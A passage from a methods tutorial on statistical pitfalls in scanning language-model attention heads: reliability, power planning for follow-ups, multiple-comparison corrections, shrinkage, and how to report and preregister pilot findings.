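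| The same advantage, on knowledge questions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Gain from using the exact questions to write practice scenarios | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The stable result in the first row is an average over many models and behaviours. The next two results each come from a single set of questions, which Blandfort and Pawar had singled out because the advantage was largest there in the development data. This is the same kind of selection as picking the top head in a scan, and the estimates shrank in the same way. Blandfort and Pawar note that the results that changed most were those estimated from the fewest situations.

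The remaining failure came instead from an imprecise test. Blandfort and Pawar expected to show that the newest large models were at most 0.05 better than smaller ones at describing their own behaviour. The difference was 0.02, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so they could not rule out an advantage above 0.05. This result did not contradict the development data.

The count of nine successes out of 13 also depends on how strict the limits were. For example, Blandfort and Pawar expected the correlation between models' unaided self-descriptions and their behaviour to be no more than 0.17, and it was 0.03. A limit that generous is easy to meet, so the size of each change is more informative than the number of successes.

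### Measuring how well head effects repeat

Before collecting new data, a researcher can use split-half reliability to estimate how much the results will change. The researcher divides the examples into two halves, computes every head's effect in each half, and calculates the correlation between the two sets of effects.

Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, used this method to study a small change to a head's output. They removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the current token's value vector, a list of numbers that the head reads at every token. They did this to one head at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text, using two halves of 64 documents each.

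| Model | Heads | Reliability of the effect on prediction | Reliability of the alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.80 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 0.42 | 0.994 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 0.53 | 0.991 |

The last column is for a different measurement on the same heads, the alignment between each head's output and the value vector. This alignment was almost perfectly repeatable in every model. The effect of removing the aligned part of the output was much noisier, even though both measurements used the same documents.

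A reliability of 0.42 means, roughly, that real differences between heads account for 42% of the variation in one half and noise accounts for the rest. It also predicts how much a top result will shrink. If a head's effect is two standard deviations above average in one half, it should be about 0.84 standard deviations above average in the other (0.42 × 2). With a reliability of 0.80, it should be about 1.6 above.

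More data improves reliability. If r is the current reliability, the amount of data must increase by a factor of

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

to reach a reliability of R. For Pythia-160M to match GPT-2's 0.80, k is about 5.5, so each half would need about 355 documents instead of 64.

The reliability of a head ranking depends on the measurement as well as the model. In GPT-2 small, Huang's ranking had a reliability of 0.974, while Basavaraj and Kumar's had a reliability of 0.80. Huang removed whole heads and used nearly identical examples. Basavaraj and Kumar removed a small part of each head's output and used ordinary text.

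This check also helps interpret weak correlations. Basavaraj and Kumar tested whether a head's alignment predicts the effect of removing the aligned part. In Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.15, or about 0.23 after adjusting for measurement noise. In the larger Pythia-2.8B, the correlation was 0.003 even though the effects had a reliability of 0.63, so noise is less likely to explain the missing relationship.

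In an earlier run on Pythia-160M, the effect of removing a head had a correlation of 0.487 with a version of the alignment measure that subtracts the average alignment with earlier tokens. When Basavaraj and Kumar repeated the analysis, the correlation was 0.189. They had changed several things between the two runs, including the length of the texts and how they combined the two halves, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

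In a scan of 40 answers, each half would have ten answers per group. The true values of d would need a standard deviation of about 0.4 across heads to give a reliability of 0.42. If no head carried a signal, the reliability would be about zero on average, although correlations between heads could make it well above or below zero in a single scan. A high reliability doesn't rule out a confound such as answer length, because heads that respond to length would rank highly in both halves.

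### Planning a follow-up from a pilot

Suppose a researcher has scanned 40 answers, found that L14H9 has the largest d, and wants to test that head alone on new answers. For 80% power at a two-sided threshold of 0.05, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² + 1

rounded up. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the threshold and the power. The added 1 allows for having to estimate the standard deviation. For a true d of 0.8, this gives 26 answers per group.

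Using the pilot's d to plan the next study can make that study much too small when the d is the top result of a scan. If the pilot's d is 1.3, the formula gives 11 answers per group. If the true d is 0.5, a study of that size has only a 20% chance of finding it. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* gives a nearly identical example, in which planning from a d of 1.34 leads to 10 people per group and 19% power. A d of 1.34 is also the median top result in the simulated scan of 5,120 statistics with no signal.

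The table below shows the consequences of planning from different values.

| d used for planning | Answers per group | Smallest significant d | Power if true d is 0.5 | Power if true d is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 11 | 0.89 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 26 | 0.56 | 42% | 19% |
| 0.65 | 39 | 0.45 | 59% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 0.35 | 80% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 176 | 0.21 | over 99% | 80% |

With 11 answers per group, the follow-up will probably miss a true d of 0.5. If it does detect the effect, the observed d will be at least 0.89 and will seem to confirm a large effect.

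Some researchers reduce the pilot's estimate before using it. *Finding the right power balance* notes that large replication projects have often found effects about half the size of the originals. Halving 1.3 gives 0.65, which leads to a sample of 39 per group. That is better than using the full estimate, but power is still only 59% if the true d is 0.5. Halving is also too small a reduction for the top result of a large scan, because the true effect may be zero.

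Another option is to base the follow-up's sample size on the lower end of the pilot's confidence interval. *Proposal of a Selection Protocol for Replication of Studies* uses this as a fallback when a study doesn't report enough information for BUCSS, a software package that adjusts effect sizes for publication bias and uncertainty. For a d of 1.3 with 20 answers per group, the ordinary 95% interval starts at about 0.6, so the follow-up would need 45 answers per group.

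After a Bonferroni adjustment for 5,120 comparisons, the confidence interval includes zero, so it can't be used to calculate a sample size. The pilot suggests which head to test but gives almost no information about the size of its effect.

Using half of the pilot answers to choose the head and the other half to measure d would remove the selection inflation, but with ten answers per group the estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.9. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial on sample sizes, calls pilot studies "next to worthless" for estimating effect sizes, though useful for checking that a procedure works.

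It is usually safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter, which depends on what the head is for. If a detector would be useless with an AUROC below 0.70, the smallest useful d is about 0.74 under the normal model, and the researcher needs 30 answers per group. If the goal is to understand the model and a d of 0.3 would be interesting, the researcher needs 176 per group. Such a study may miss smaller effects, but the researcher has already decided that those don't matter.

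A significant result in such a study shows only that the effect is probably not zero. To show that the AUROC is above 0.70, the researcher would need the whole confidence interval to be above that value, which takes a larger sample unless the true AUROC is much higher.

The researcher can also retest the top five heads instead of only the first. In the simulated scan of 40 answers, a head with a true d of 1 ranks first about 17% of the time and in the top five about 35% of the time. Testing all five with a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.01 and raises the sample needed to detect a d of 1 from 17 to 26 answers per group. The larger sample seems worthwhile when labels are easy to get, since the most likely reason for a failed follow-up is that the researcher picked the wrong head.

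## Choosing a correction or a held-out design

Whether to use a correction or a held-out design depends mainly on what the researcher wants to claim. The table below gives a suitable method for each of four claims.

| Claim | Method | What remains unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one head carries a signal | One permutation test for the whole scan | Which head it is | Robbani's search of Mistral-7B |
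| A named head carries a signal | Family-wise control over every comparison, or a test of that head on new answers | Whether the head matters to the model's output | L11H16 in the same search |
| Most heads on a shortlist carry a signal | False discovery rate control | Which heads on the list are false positives | The census of video-model heads by Ha and colleagues |
| A detector works on new outputs | Performance on held-out answers | Whether any particular head is important | TOHA, the hallucination detector |

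A researcher running a permutation test of the whole scan still has to choose what to compute in each shuffle. The largest d works well if one or two heads carry a strong signal. If the signal is weak and widespread, counting the p-values below 0.05 works better. In the earlier example where all 5,120 statistics had a true d of 0.2, that count is about 14 standard deviations above the no-signal average if the statistics are independent, and more than four above it if they come in groups of ten near-copies. A test based on the largest d would detect the same signal only about a quarter of the time, even with independent statistics.

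Some studies make several of these claims, and each needs its own method. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the Holm correction for claims about individual features of GPT-2 small. They also trained a classifier to predict the model's errors from the 100 features with the largest d, and its cross-validated AUROC was 0.927. A classifier trained on the raw activity, without feature selection, scored 0.929.

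They appear to have ranked the features on all 300 prompts before cross-validating, which could inflate the first figure, and the Holm correction does not correct for that. Their conclusion that the features add no predictive power is still reasonable, because any inflation would have favoured the features.

### Whether exploratory scans need a correction

Many researchers would call a scan of 40 answers exploratory and see no need to correct for multiple comparisons. Even *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which recommends comparing findings with random networks and reporting uncertainty, says its framework is "not meant for exploratory work", because such work generates hypotheses instead of testing them.

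In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued against routine correction. He argued that it rests on a "universal null hypothesis", under which chance is the default explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas empirical science assumes that nature follows regular laws. Corrections also make researchers miss real effects, and Rothman thought scientists should be more willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong.

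*Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (Rothman, 2014) restates the argument with two extreme cases. If scientists studied random numbers, every significant result would be a false positive and corrections would make sense. If every association they tested were real, false positives would be impossible and a correction could only hide real effects. Rothman therefore wants researchers to judge how closely their data resemble random numbers, and how harmful each kind of error is, before they apply a correction. He places studies of genetic variants between these extremes.

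Defenders of strict control reply that a correction doesn't depend on the universal null hypothesis. Frane points out that Bonferroni limits the chance of any false positive even when some effects are real, so it supports statements about individual hypotheses. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) presents corrections as protection against wrong conclusions and as underused in biomedical research. Arias-Castro (2016) considers an ideal field in which nobody introduces bias. Even there, the real effects become impossible to identify reliably once the hypotheses vastly outnumber them.

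Researchers can apply a lenient standard loosely, as some have in brain imaging. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* examined 225 papers, 152 of which cited that work to justify their statistical threshold. Only 30 of the 152 used its default recommendations. Another 78 used various uncorrected thresholds with a minimum cluster size, mostly without explaining why.

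### Shrinking the estimates

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, reject both routine correction and uncorrected estimates. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about estimates that have the wrong sign or are much too large. They recommend a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and pulls each estimate towards the overall average. This pull, called shrinkage, is stronger for noisier estimates.

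If the true effects of the heads follow a normal distribution around zero, the formula is

shrunk d = observed d × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the observed d, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across heads. With 20 answers per group, s² is about 0.1. Suppose L14H9 has an observed d of 1.30 and τ is 0.2. The multiplier is 0.04/0.14, or 0.29, so the shrunk estimate is 0.37. If τ is 0.1, the shrunk estimate is 0.12. A Bonferroni correction would leave the estimate at 1.30 and affect only whether it counts as significant.

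The researcher can estimate τ from the scan. Noise alone gives the observed values of d a variance of about 0.1, and any variance above that is an estimate of τ². In a scan with no signal, this excess is close to zero, so the top head's d of 1.30 shrinks to nearly zero.

Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on SAT coaching in eight schools. The largest estimated gain was 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and their multilevel model reduced it to 11. They then simulated the experiment 1,000 times with true effects that varied little between schools. Without a correction, 47% of the simulations had at least one significant difference between two schools, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With the multilevel model, these figures were 5% and 89%, but only 0.5% of all differences were significant, compared with 7% without a correction.

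Shrinkage works well only if the model roughly describes the real effects. Suppose that one head has a true d of 1 and the other 5,119 statistics have no signal. The average squared effect, which takes the place of τ² in the formula, is then about 0.0002. The normal model would shrink an observed d of 1.30 to 0.003, nearly erasing the only real effect in the scan. A model that allows for many zeros and a few large effects could avoid this, but its estimate for a single head would depend heavily on the assumed frequency of large effects. The results in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) also explicitly assume that the prior distribution and the data model are correct.

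Gelman and colleagues accept that effects of exactly zero can make sense in genetics, where controlling the false discovery rate may be more useful than in social science. Since writing this paper, Gelman has remarked that "now I spend lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons", which he called one of life's horrible ironies (quoted in *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations*, 2014).

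### Choosing the heads first

Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, agree that researchers need protection from too many false leads but think the usual corrections suit exploration badly. They consider family-wise control too strict because later experiments can weed out false positives. False discovery rate control is less strict, but its guarantee doesn't cover a shorter list that the researcher picks from the findings, as in the census of video-model heads.

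Their method reverses the usual order by letting the researcher look at the results and pick any set of hypotheses before calculating an upper limit on how many are false positives. The limit holds with 95% confidence for every possible set at once, so choosing a set after seeing the data does not invalidate it.

To see how this works, take four independent tests with p-values of 0.051, 0.064, 0.097 and 0.108. None is significant alone. But Fisher's method can test whether two effects are both absent. If k is the product of their p-values, the joint p-value is

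k × (1 − ln k)

Among the first three tests, the pair with the weakest evidence has p-values of 0.064 and 0.097, which give a joint p-value of 0.038. The other two pairs have smaller joint p-values, and so do all the larger sets that contain any of these pairs. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that no two of the three are both false positives, and so that at least two of the effects are real, though the method doesn't identify which ones.

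Goeman and Solari also apply this method to 16 possible side effects of a drug, with p-values from 0.02 upwards. None is significant under family-wise or false discovery rate control. A researcher might notice that diarrhoea, nausea and stomatitis (inflammation of the mouth) all involve the digestive system. The method gives 95% confidence that at least one of these three is a real side effect, and that at least five of the ten candidates with the smallest p-values are real.

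These figures assume independent tests. Goeman and Solari admit that this assumption is debatable here, and it would be wrong for attention heads. They describe versions of the method for dependent tests, including one based on permutations. The researcher also has to list all the hypotheses beforehand, so a statistic invented halfway through the scan would not be covered. For attention heads, the method seems most useful when a group of related heads shows moderate effects, but it adds little when the researcher wants to identify a single head.

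### Zero effects, families and false leads

Part of this dispute is about whether effects can be exactly zero. Exact zeros are probably rare in a trained network. Mazaheri, for example, found that 94 of 96 heads changed their attention when the question changed. But in a scan of 40 answers, a very small effect is hard to tell from zero. A head with a true d of 0.05 would have a p-value below 0.05 in about 5.3% of samples, and a third of those results would have the wrong sign. So even if Gelman and colleagues are right that no effect is exactly zero, an uncorrected list of the top heads could still be almost entirely noise.

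The sides also disagree about which tests belong in the family. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* objects that a correction makes the meaning of one finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, give an example from a cancer drug study with ten comparisons. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for the Karnofsky index, a measure of how well patients function. A Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07, which is not significant. Another group that requested the same data to study only this index could have reported 0.007 as significant.

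Two researchers could likewise need different corrections when testing L14H9 on the same answers. One who found the head in a scan has to correct for 5,120 comparisons, while a colleague who had already identified it in another study can test it alone. As Gelman and Loken point out, a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. Given other data, the first researcher would probably have reported another head, while the colleague would still have reported L14H9. But a reader often can't tell from the paper whether the head was found in the scan or chosen beforehand. Using new answers largely removes the problem, because both researchers would then be testing one head they had named in advance.

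A false lead does more harm in some fields than in others. Pawitan and Sjölander describe how geneticists spent roughly the 1980s to the early 2000s on links between single genes and diseases, few of which anyone could replicate. After that experience, the field accepted a p-value threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for scans of the whole genome, even though it misses many real effects. Geneticists usually apply this threshold to each trait separately, so they do not correct for the number of traits they study.

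Ronald Fisher also thought about the 0.05 threshold in terms of wasted follow-ups. Cremers and colleagues quote his 1925 statement that it would lead a researcher to follow up a false indication "only once in 22 trials". At the same threshold, a large scan with no signal produces hundreds of false indications at once.

Following up a false lead takes almost no effort if a program can grade new answers, as it often can for trivia questions, but much more if an expert has to judge each one. Rothman's advice to pursue uncertain leads is therefore sensible for a researcher who can label more answers before publishing, but less so for one who publishes the lead straight away and leaves other people to check it. Pawitan and Sjölander make a similar point about the public, which has less patience than scientists for provisional findings.

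### Dividing 80 labels

Suppose a researcher has 80 labelled answers, half of them correct, and scans 5,120 independent statistics. One statistic has a true d of 0.8, and the rest have no signal. The table below gives the approximate chance of finding that one statistic under several designs. All tests are two-sided, and each design has at most about a 5% chance of any false positive.

| Design | Total labels | Chance of finding the real head |
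|---|---|---|
| Scan 80 answers with a Bonferroni correction | 80 | 14% |
| Scan 40, test the top head on the other 40 | 80 | 5% |
| Scan 60, test the top head on the other 20 | 80 | 7% |
| Scan 80, test the top head on 52 new answers | 132 | 27% |
| Scan 80, test the top five heads on 52 new answers | 132 | 32% |
| Scan 132 answers with a Bonferroni correction | 132 | 50% |

With 80 labeled answers, scanning all of them with a Bonferroni correction finds the real head almost three times as often as scanning one half and testing the top head on the other. The Bonferroni threshold is a t of 4.73, or an observed d of 1.06, and the real head exceeds it in about one scan in seven. With the split, the real head ranks first in the 40-answer scan about 7% of the time. When it does, it passes the test on the other half 69% of the time, so the split finds it about one time in 21.

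The split fails mostly because the scan picks the wrong head. Moving 20 labels from the test to the scan raises the chance of picking the right head to 18%, but the test then has only 39% power.

Labeling new answers to test the head the scan picks improves these odds because the scan can still use all 80 original answers. It then ranks the real head first about 34% of the time. The follow-up tests only one head, so its threshold is 0.05 instead of 0.00001, and 52 new answers would confirm a d of 0.8 about 81% of the time. A researcher who already knew which head to test could skip the scan and detect the effect 94% of the time with the original 80 labels.

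But comparing 132 labels with 80 is unfair. If the researcher adds the new answers to the old ones and scans all 132 with a Bonferroni correction, the chance of finding the real head rises to 50%, compared with 27% for testing the top head separately.

Geneticists found the same thing in two-stage studies, which measure many genetic markers in some of the participants and then only the most promising markers in the rest. Skol and colleagues showed in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) that analysing both stages together almost always has more power than treating the second as a separate replication, even though the joint analysis needs a stricter threshold. As *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains, a joint analysis uses the strength of each first-stage result, not just whether it passed a threshold.

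Geneticists used two stages because measuring every marker in every person was expensive. With a language model, the labels usually cost the most, and measuring every head on a new answer takes little extra compute. A researcher who only wants to detect a signal therefore has little reason to drop heads after the first stage.

The researcher has to decide beforehand to test only once, after collecting all the answers. Pawitan and Sjölander give the example of someone who tests 100 samples and adds another 100 if the result is not significant. To keep the error rate at 5%, that person has to use a threshold of 2.18 standard errors for each test instead of the usual 1.96.

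One remaining advantage of testing the named head separately is a better estimate of its effect. In the scan of 132 answers, a head passes only if its observed d is at least 0.80, so when the head with the real effect passes, its reported d averages about 0.95. On the 52 new answers alone, the average is close to the true value of 0.8 if the researcher reports the result whether or not it is significant.

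The test also stays valid even if the researcher tried several prompts and exclusion rules on the first 80 answers and didn't record them all, whereas a joint analysis can't correct for unrecorded choices.

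## How to report a pilot finding

A researcher may want to publish a scan before testing its top head on new answers, or may not have enough labels for a test. Readers then have to decide from the paper whether the head is worth following up. The head's d and p-value are little help, because the same values could come from one planned comparison or from a search through thousands.

### What readers need to know

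Suppose the largest difference in a scan of 5,120 statistics on 40 answers is at L14H9, with a d of 1.35. The table below lists what the researcher should report, with an example of each. The figures are invented but typical of a scan with no signal.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Every comparison | Five statistics at each of 1,024 heads in 32 layers, averaged over the answer tokens, with differences in either direction counted |
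| Choices tried and dropped | A second prompt, tried on ten other answers |
| Independent examples | 40 questions with one answer each, 20 correct and 20 wrong |
| How people made the labels | Two people compared 42 answers with reference answers before anyone computed the statistics, and dropped the two on which they disagreed |
| Selection rule | Largest d, ignoring its sign |
| Results over all heads | 271 p-values below 0.05, compared with 256 expected by chance; top five values of d from 1.12 to 1.35; all 5,120 values in a file |
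| Best result under shuffled labels | Median d of 1.28; 309 of 1,000 shuffles reached 1.35 |
| Held-out estimate, with its interval | None |

Choices that the researcher tried and dropped can matter a lot. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model family, system prompt and treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a check on robustness.

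If a researcher tried 15 prompts before settling on one, readers need to know, because the researcher may have kept the prompt that gave the expected pattern. Vaccaro does not consider trying several prompts misconduct.

Researchers should also report any decision to narrow the search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating a short list of candidates as an assumption, so that readers don't mistake it for a finding. Someone who scanned only layers 10 to 20 should explain why and say whether they had already looked at the other layers.

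### Rewriting an overclaim

A researcher could describe the scan above like this:

> We identify L14H9 as an error-detecting head, whose attention entropy strongly separates wrong answers from correct ones (d = 1.35, p = 0.0001, AUROC = 0.83).

The numbers are right for a single comparison, but the sentence leaves out the other 5,119. It also gives the head a function, detecting errors, that the scan did not test. A better version would be:

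> In an exploratory scan, we compared 20 correct and 20 wrong answers to trivia questions on five attention statistics at each of the model's 1,024 heads, for a total of 5,120 two-sided comparisons. The largest difference was in the normalised entropy of L14H9, which was higher on wrong answers (d = 1.35). Noise alone often produces a maximum this large. When we shuffled the labels 1,000 times and repeated the scan each time, the largest d had a median of 1.28 and reached 1.35 in 309 shuffles (p = 0.31). The scan therefore gives little evidence that L14H9 responds differently to wrong answers, although it was too small to rule out a real difference. We have no held-out estimate of the effect, and 1.35 is probably much too high. We will test L14H9 alone on 128 new answers, following the plan in the appendix.

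This version also avoids the opposite mistake of concluding that no head carries a signal. With these shuffled results, a head would need an observed d of about 1.56 to pass at the 0.05 level, and a head with a true d of 1 would pass only about 7% of the time.

Many people will read only the abstract, so it needs the same caution. One sentence is enough: "An exploratory scan of 5,120 attention statistics on 40 answers suggested one head for further testing, but shuffling the labels often produced an effect at least as large."

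### When the top head beats the shuffled labels

The same d of 1.35 can be stronger evidence in another scan. If the 5,120 statistics overlapped so much that they behaved like about 240 independent ones, shuffled labels would rarely produce a d that large. The researcher could then write:

> The largest of the 5,120 differences was in the normalised entropy of L14H9, which was higher on wrong answers (d = 1.35). When we shuffled the labels 1,000 times and repeated the scan, the largest d had a median of 1.01 and reached 1.35 in 29 shuffles (p = 0.030). A difference this large would be unusual if no head carried a signal. But wrong answers were longer on average (31 tokens compared with 24), so the head may respond to length instead of errors. The true difference is probably well below 1.35 because we picked the largest of many estimates. We have no held-out estimate. We will test L14H9 alone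 on 128 new answers and adjust for length in a second analysis.

This paragraph makes a stronger claim about whether L14H9 differs between the groups, but not about the size of the difference. Only a d above about 1.29 could pass the test in this scan. If the true d were 0.5, any d that passed would be at least 2.6 times the true value.

### Guidance from medical pilot trials

Medical researchers widely use the CONSORT checklist to report randomised trials, and *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) extends it with detailed guidance for pilot trials. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* updated the main checklist but recommends using the existing extensions for now.

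Eldridge and colleagues define a pilot trial as a small-scale version of all or part of a future trial. It is run to find out whether the larger trial can and should go ahead. They advise against formally testing whether the treatment works, because a pilot is usually too small to detect an effect. Researchers who report the difference between treatments would typically give a 95% confidence interval and no p-value. If they run an underpowered test anyway, they should say that it is underpowered.

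A scan is not a randomised trial, but Eldridge and colleagues expect many of their principles to apply to other kinds of pilot. Their advice about confidence intervals needs changing for a scan. In a trial, the researchers name the outcome before they see the data, so the ordinary interval is valid. The ordinary interval for L14H9 does not account for the search that selected that head, so the researcher should leave the interval out or adjust it for all 5,120 comparisons.

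The shuffled-label p-value is still worth reporting because it accounts for the search across heads. The test has low power, though, so a p-value of 0.31 should not count as evidence that L14H9 has no signal.

A researcher can also use a pilot scan to judge whether a larger study is practical, for example by recording how often the model answers wrongly, how often labellers disagree and how many answers are unusable. These figures are imprecise with 40 answers, but selection doesn't inflate them, because the researcher didn't pick them for being large.

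Eldridge and colleagues ask researchers to report any criteria they set beforehand for going ahead with the main study. In one of their examples, a pilot of a training programme for family doctors, the investigators wanted at least 50% of the medical groups they contacted to take part. Only 24% did, which they took as a reason to change the protocol rather than abandon the trial. Because a small pilot can miss a strict threshold by chance, some researchers set two thresholds. They stop below the lower one, go ahead above the higher one, and consider changes in between.

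The report should then state whether the main study will go ahead as planned, with changes, or not at all. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* notes that researchers sometimes call a study a pilot only because it is small, without clearly intending to run a larger one. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* recommends registering a pilot's aims in advance, which makes it harder to shift emphasis later to a more appealing result.

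### A plan for testing L14H9

The follow-up plan should be specific enough for someone else to carry out. For L14H9, it could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Model and prompt | The same model version, settings and prompt as in the pilot, copied exactly |
| Head and statistic | Normalised entropy of L14H9, averaged over the answer tokens |
| Direction | Higher on wrong answers |
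| Exclusions | Refusals, answers under five tokens, and answers on which the two labellers disagree |
| Sample | New questions from the same source, in a fixed random order with one answer each; the first 64 correct and 64 wrong answers after exclusions |
| Success | p < 0.05 in a two-sided t-test, with the difference in the predicted direction |
| Failure | The whole 95% confidence interval for d is below 0.5 |
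| Inconclusive | Any other result |
| Second analysis | The same comparison, adjusted for answer length |
| Opening the test set | The labellers finish before anyone computes entropy, and a script already tried on the pilot data then runs once |

Under the plan, 0.5 is the smallest d that would matter, and 64 answers per group give 80% power to detect it. An observed d of at least 0.35 counts as a success, and one below about 0.15 counts as a failure. The table below gives the approximate chance of each outcome.

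| True d | Success | Inconclusive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 17% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 18% | 2% |

Without a criterion for failure, a researcher could describe almost any non-significant result as promising. In a very large study, the criterion for success should also include a minimum effect size. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a study of how language models pick up one another's identifying traits, lists one of its registered predictions as "confirmed but negligible" because the effect was only 1.2 points.

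The plan should also cover technical failures, because a script meant to run once may crash. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models that simulate video games respond to the player's actions in *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification*. Their main run stopped twice, once because of a logging bug and once because they had set the limit for rounding errors too low. The limit was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, only slightly above the pilot's largest error of 2.05 × 10⁻⁷, and the main run produced an error of 2.66 × 10⁻⁷. They admit that they should have noticed the small margin before registering the study.

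Both times, they published a dated note before restarting and kept the same random seeds. When they compared 84 units of data from the stopped runs with the final run, all 84 were identical. For L14H9, the plan could similarly require the researcher to record the fault, fix it and rerun the script on the same 128 answers.

### Labelling each analysis

A published paper may contain a pilot, a registered test and several analyses the researcher thought of along the way. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) studied whether language models work out intermediate values in arithmetic before writing an answer. An appendix lists every analysis with its status and outcome. The table below gives the main labels and an example of how each could apply to L14H9.

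| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Run before a preregistration to choose its design, with no decision rule | The scan of 40 answers |
| Exploratory | Decision rule written into the code before the data, but no frozen preregistration | A second scan that counts any head above the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima |
| Pre-registered | Thresholds and labels frozen before the run | The test on 128 new answers |
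| Post hoc, rule before running | Thought of after other results, but with a rule for reading the outcome written first | A check on whether the difference also appears in the head next to L14H9 |
| Post hoc, no rule | Thought of after other results, with no such rule | Noticing that the difference is larger in short answers |

Other researchers use these words differently, and many would call the first scan exploratory, so a paper has to define its labels. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) uses only "confirmatory", "exploratory" and "post hoc". It applies "post hoc" to any analysis chosen after seeing the results it concerns, even one that uses the confirmatory data.

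Merin's table also records how the studies influenced one another. In one preregistered study, the evidence for an intermediate value scored 0.118, below the required 0.15. Merin then preregistered a second study with a threshold of 0.025, and the result for word problems passed. The table includes the facts that Merin set the new threshold after the first study and that the result would not have passed the old one, which readers couldn't learn from "pre-registered" and "passed" alone.

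Some researchers have chosen not to give their own tests the stronger label. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes one test as developed on preliminary data and "not as pre-registered" because three early runs had suggested its criterion. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) states that the researchers set one numerical criterion after they knew the result. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), Xu and Chen ran four preregistered studies of the prompts and settings around language models. They call every result of the fourth study descriptive because they had not recorded one set of file fingerprints before the first replication run.

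*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how to report a pilot and its follow-up together. Children tend to assume that a new word refers to an object that has no name yet. Cacioli tested small language models trained on speech to children for a related effect, in which naming one of two objects makes the model less likely to use that name again. In the pilot, naming an object instead made its name more likely for all six word pairs. Cacioli reported this result as exploratory, then registered the prediction that the same increase would appear in nine combinations of model size and training length. Across 45 newly trained models, the increase appeared in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the combination.

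Readers can therefore see that the prediction came from an earlier result and check how Cacioli applied the criteria. Cacioli also registered a prediction that the effect would grow with every repetition in more than half of the cases in each of the nine combinations. This held in eight combinations, but the ninth reached 48%. Cacioli calls the prediction partially confirmed, but it failed by the registered criterion. The clearest report would state that the prediction failed and that eight of the nine combinations met the threshold.

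### What preregistration can guarantee

To preregister a study, a researcher publishes a dated plan before collecting the data. Readers can then check whether the hypothesis, exclusions or analysis changed afterwards, but they have to trust whoever recorded the date. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) acknowledges that the dates on its plan are self-attested because the researchers kept it in a local repository. A public registry avoids this problem.

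A public date still doesn't prove that the data came later, and new data are easy to generate when a language model produces the answers and a program grades them. If L14H9 carries no signal, the registered test has a 2.5% chance of success. Someone who secretly generated 28 sets of 128 answers would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one set that succeeds. They could then register the plan and present that set as new. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data, but Vaccaro accepts that this does not guarantee honesty.

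A public randomness beacon, which publishes unpredictable numbers at set times, offers better protection. Xu and colleagues registered their study of game models 96 seconds before the beacon was due to publish the number that set their random seeds. For L14H9, the researcher could register a large list of questions and use a later beacon number to decide their order. Even a researcher who had secretly tested the whole list could not then choose a lucky sample from it.

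This does not remove the influence of what the researcher learned beforehand. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) also used a beacon, after the researchers had sealed and abandoned three earlier attempts without reading any results. The paper notes that lessons from those attempts could still have shaped the final design and thresholds.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose testing on a model that does not exist yet. The researcher registers the analysis, along with rules for which future models qualify, and then runs it on the first qualifying model released. They tried this on two tasks where they knew there was no effect. One used language models to look for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before such models were widely available. In both tasks, when a choice of prompt and settings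 produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model about 73% of the time.

That leaves about a quarter of the false effects. The method also can't confirm a claim about L14H9, because the head with that number in another model may do something different. The method could test a general procedure, such as averaging a statistic over a model's strongest copying heads.

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because a researcher can easily search for a version that works. Vaccaro also argues that sharing code is not enough, because it reveals only the final version and busy reviewers rarely test other versions.

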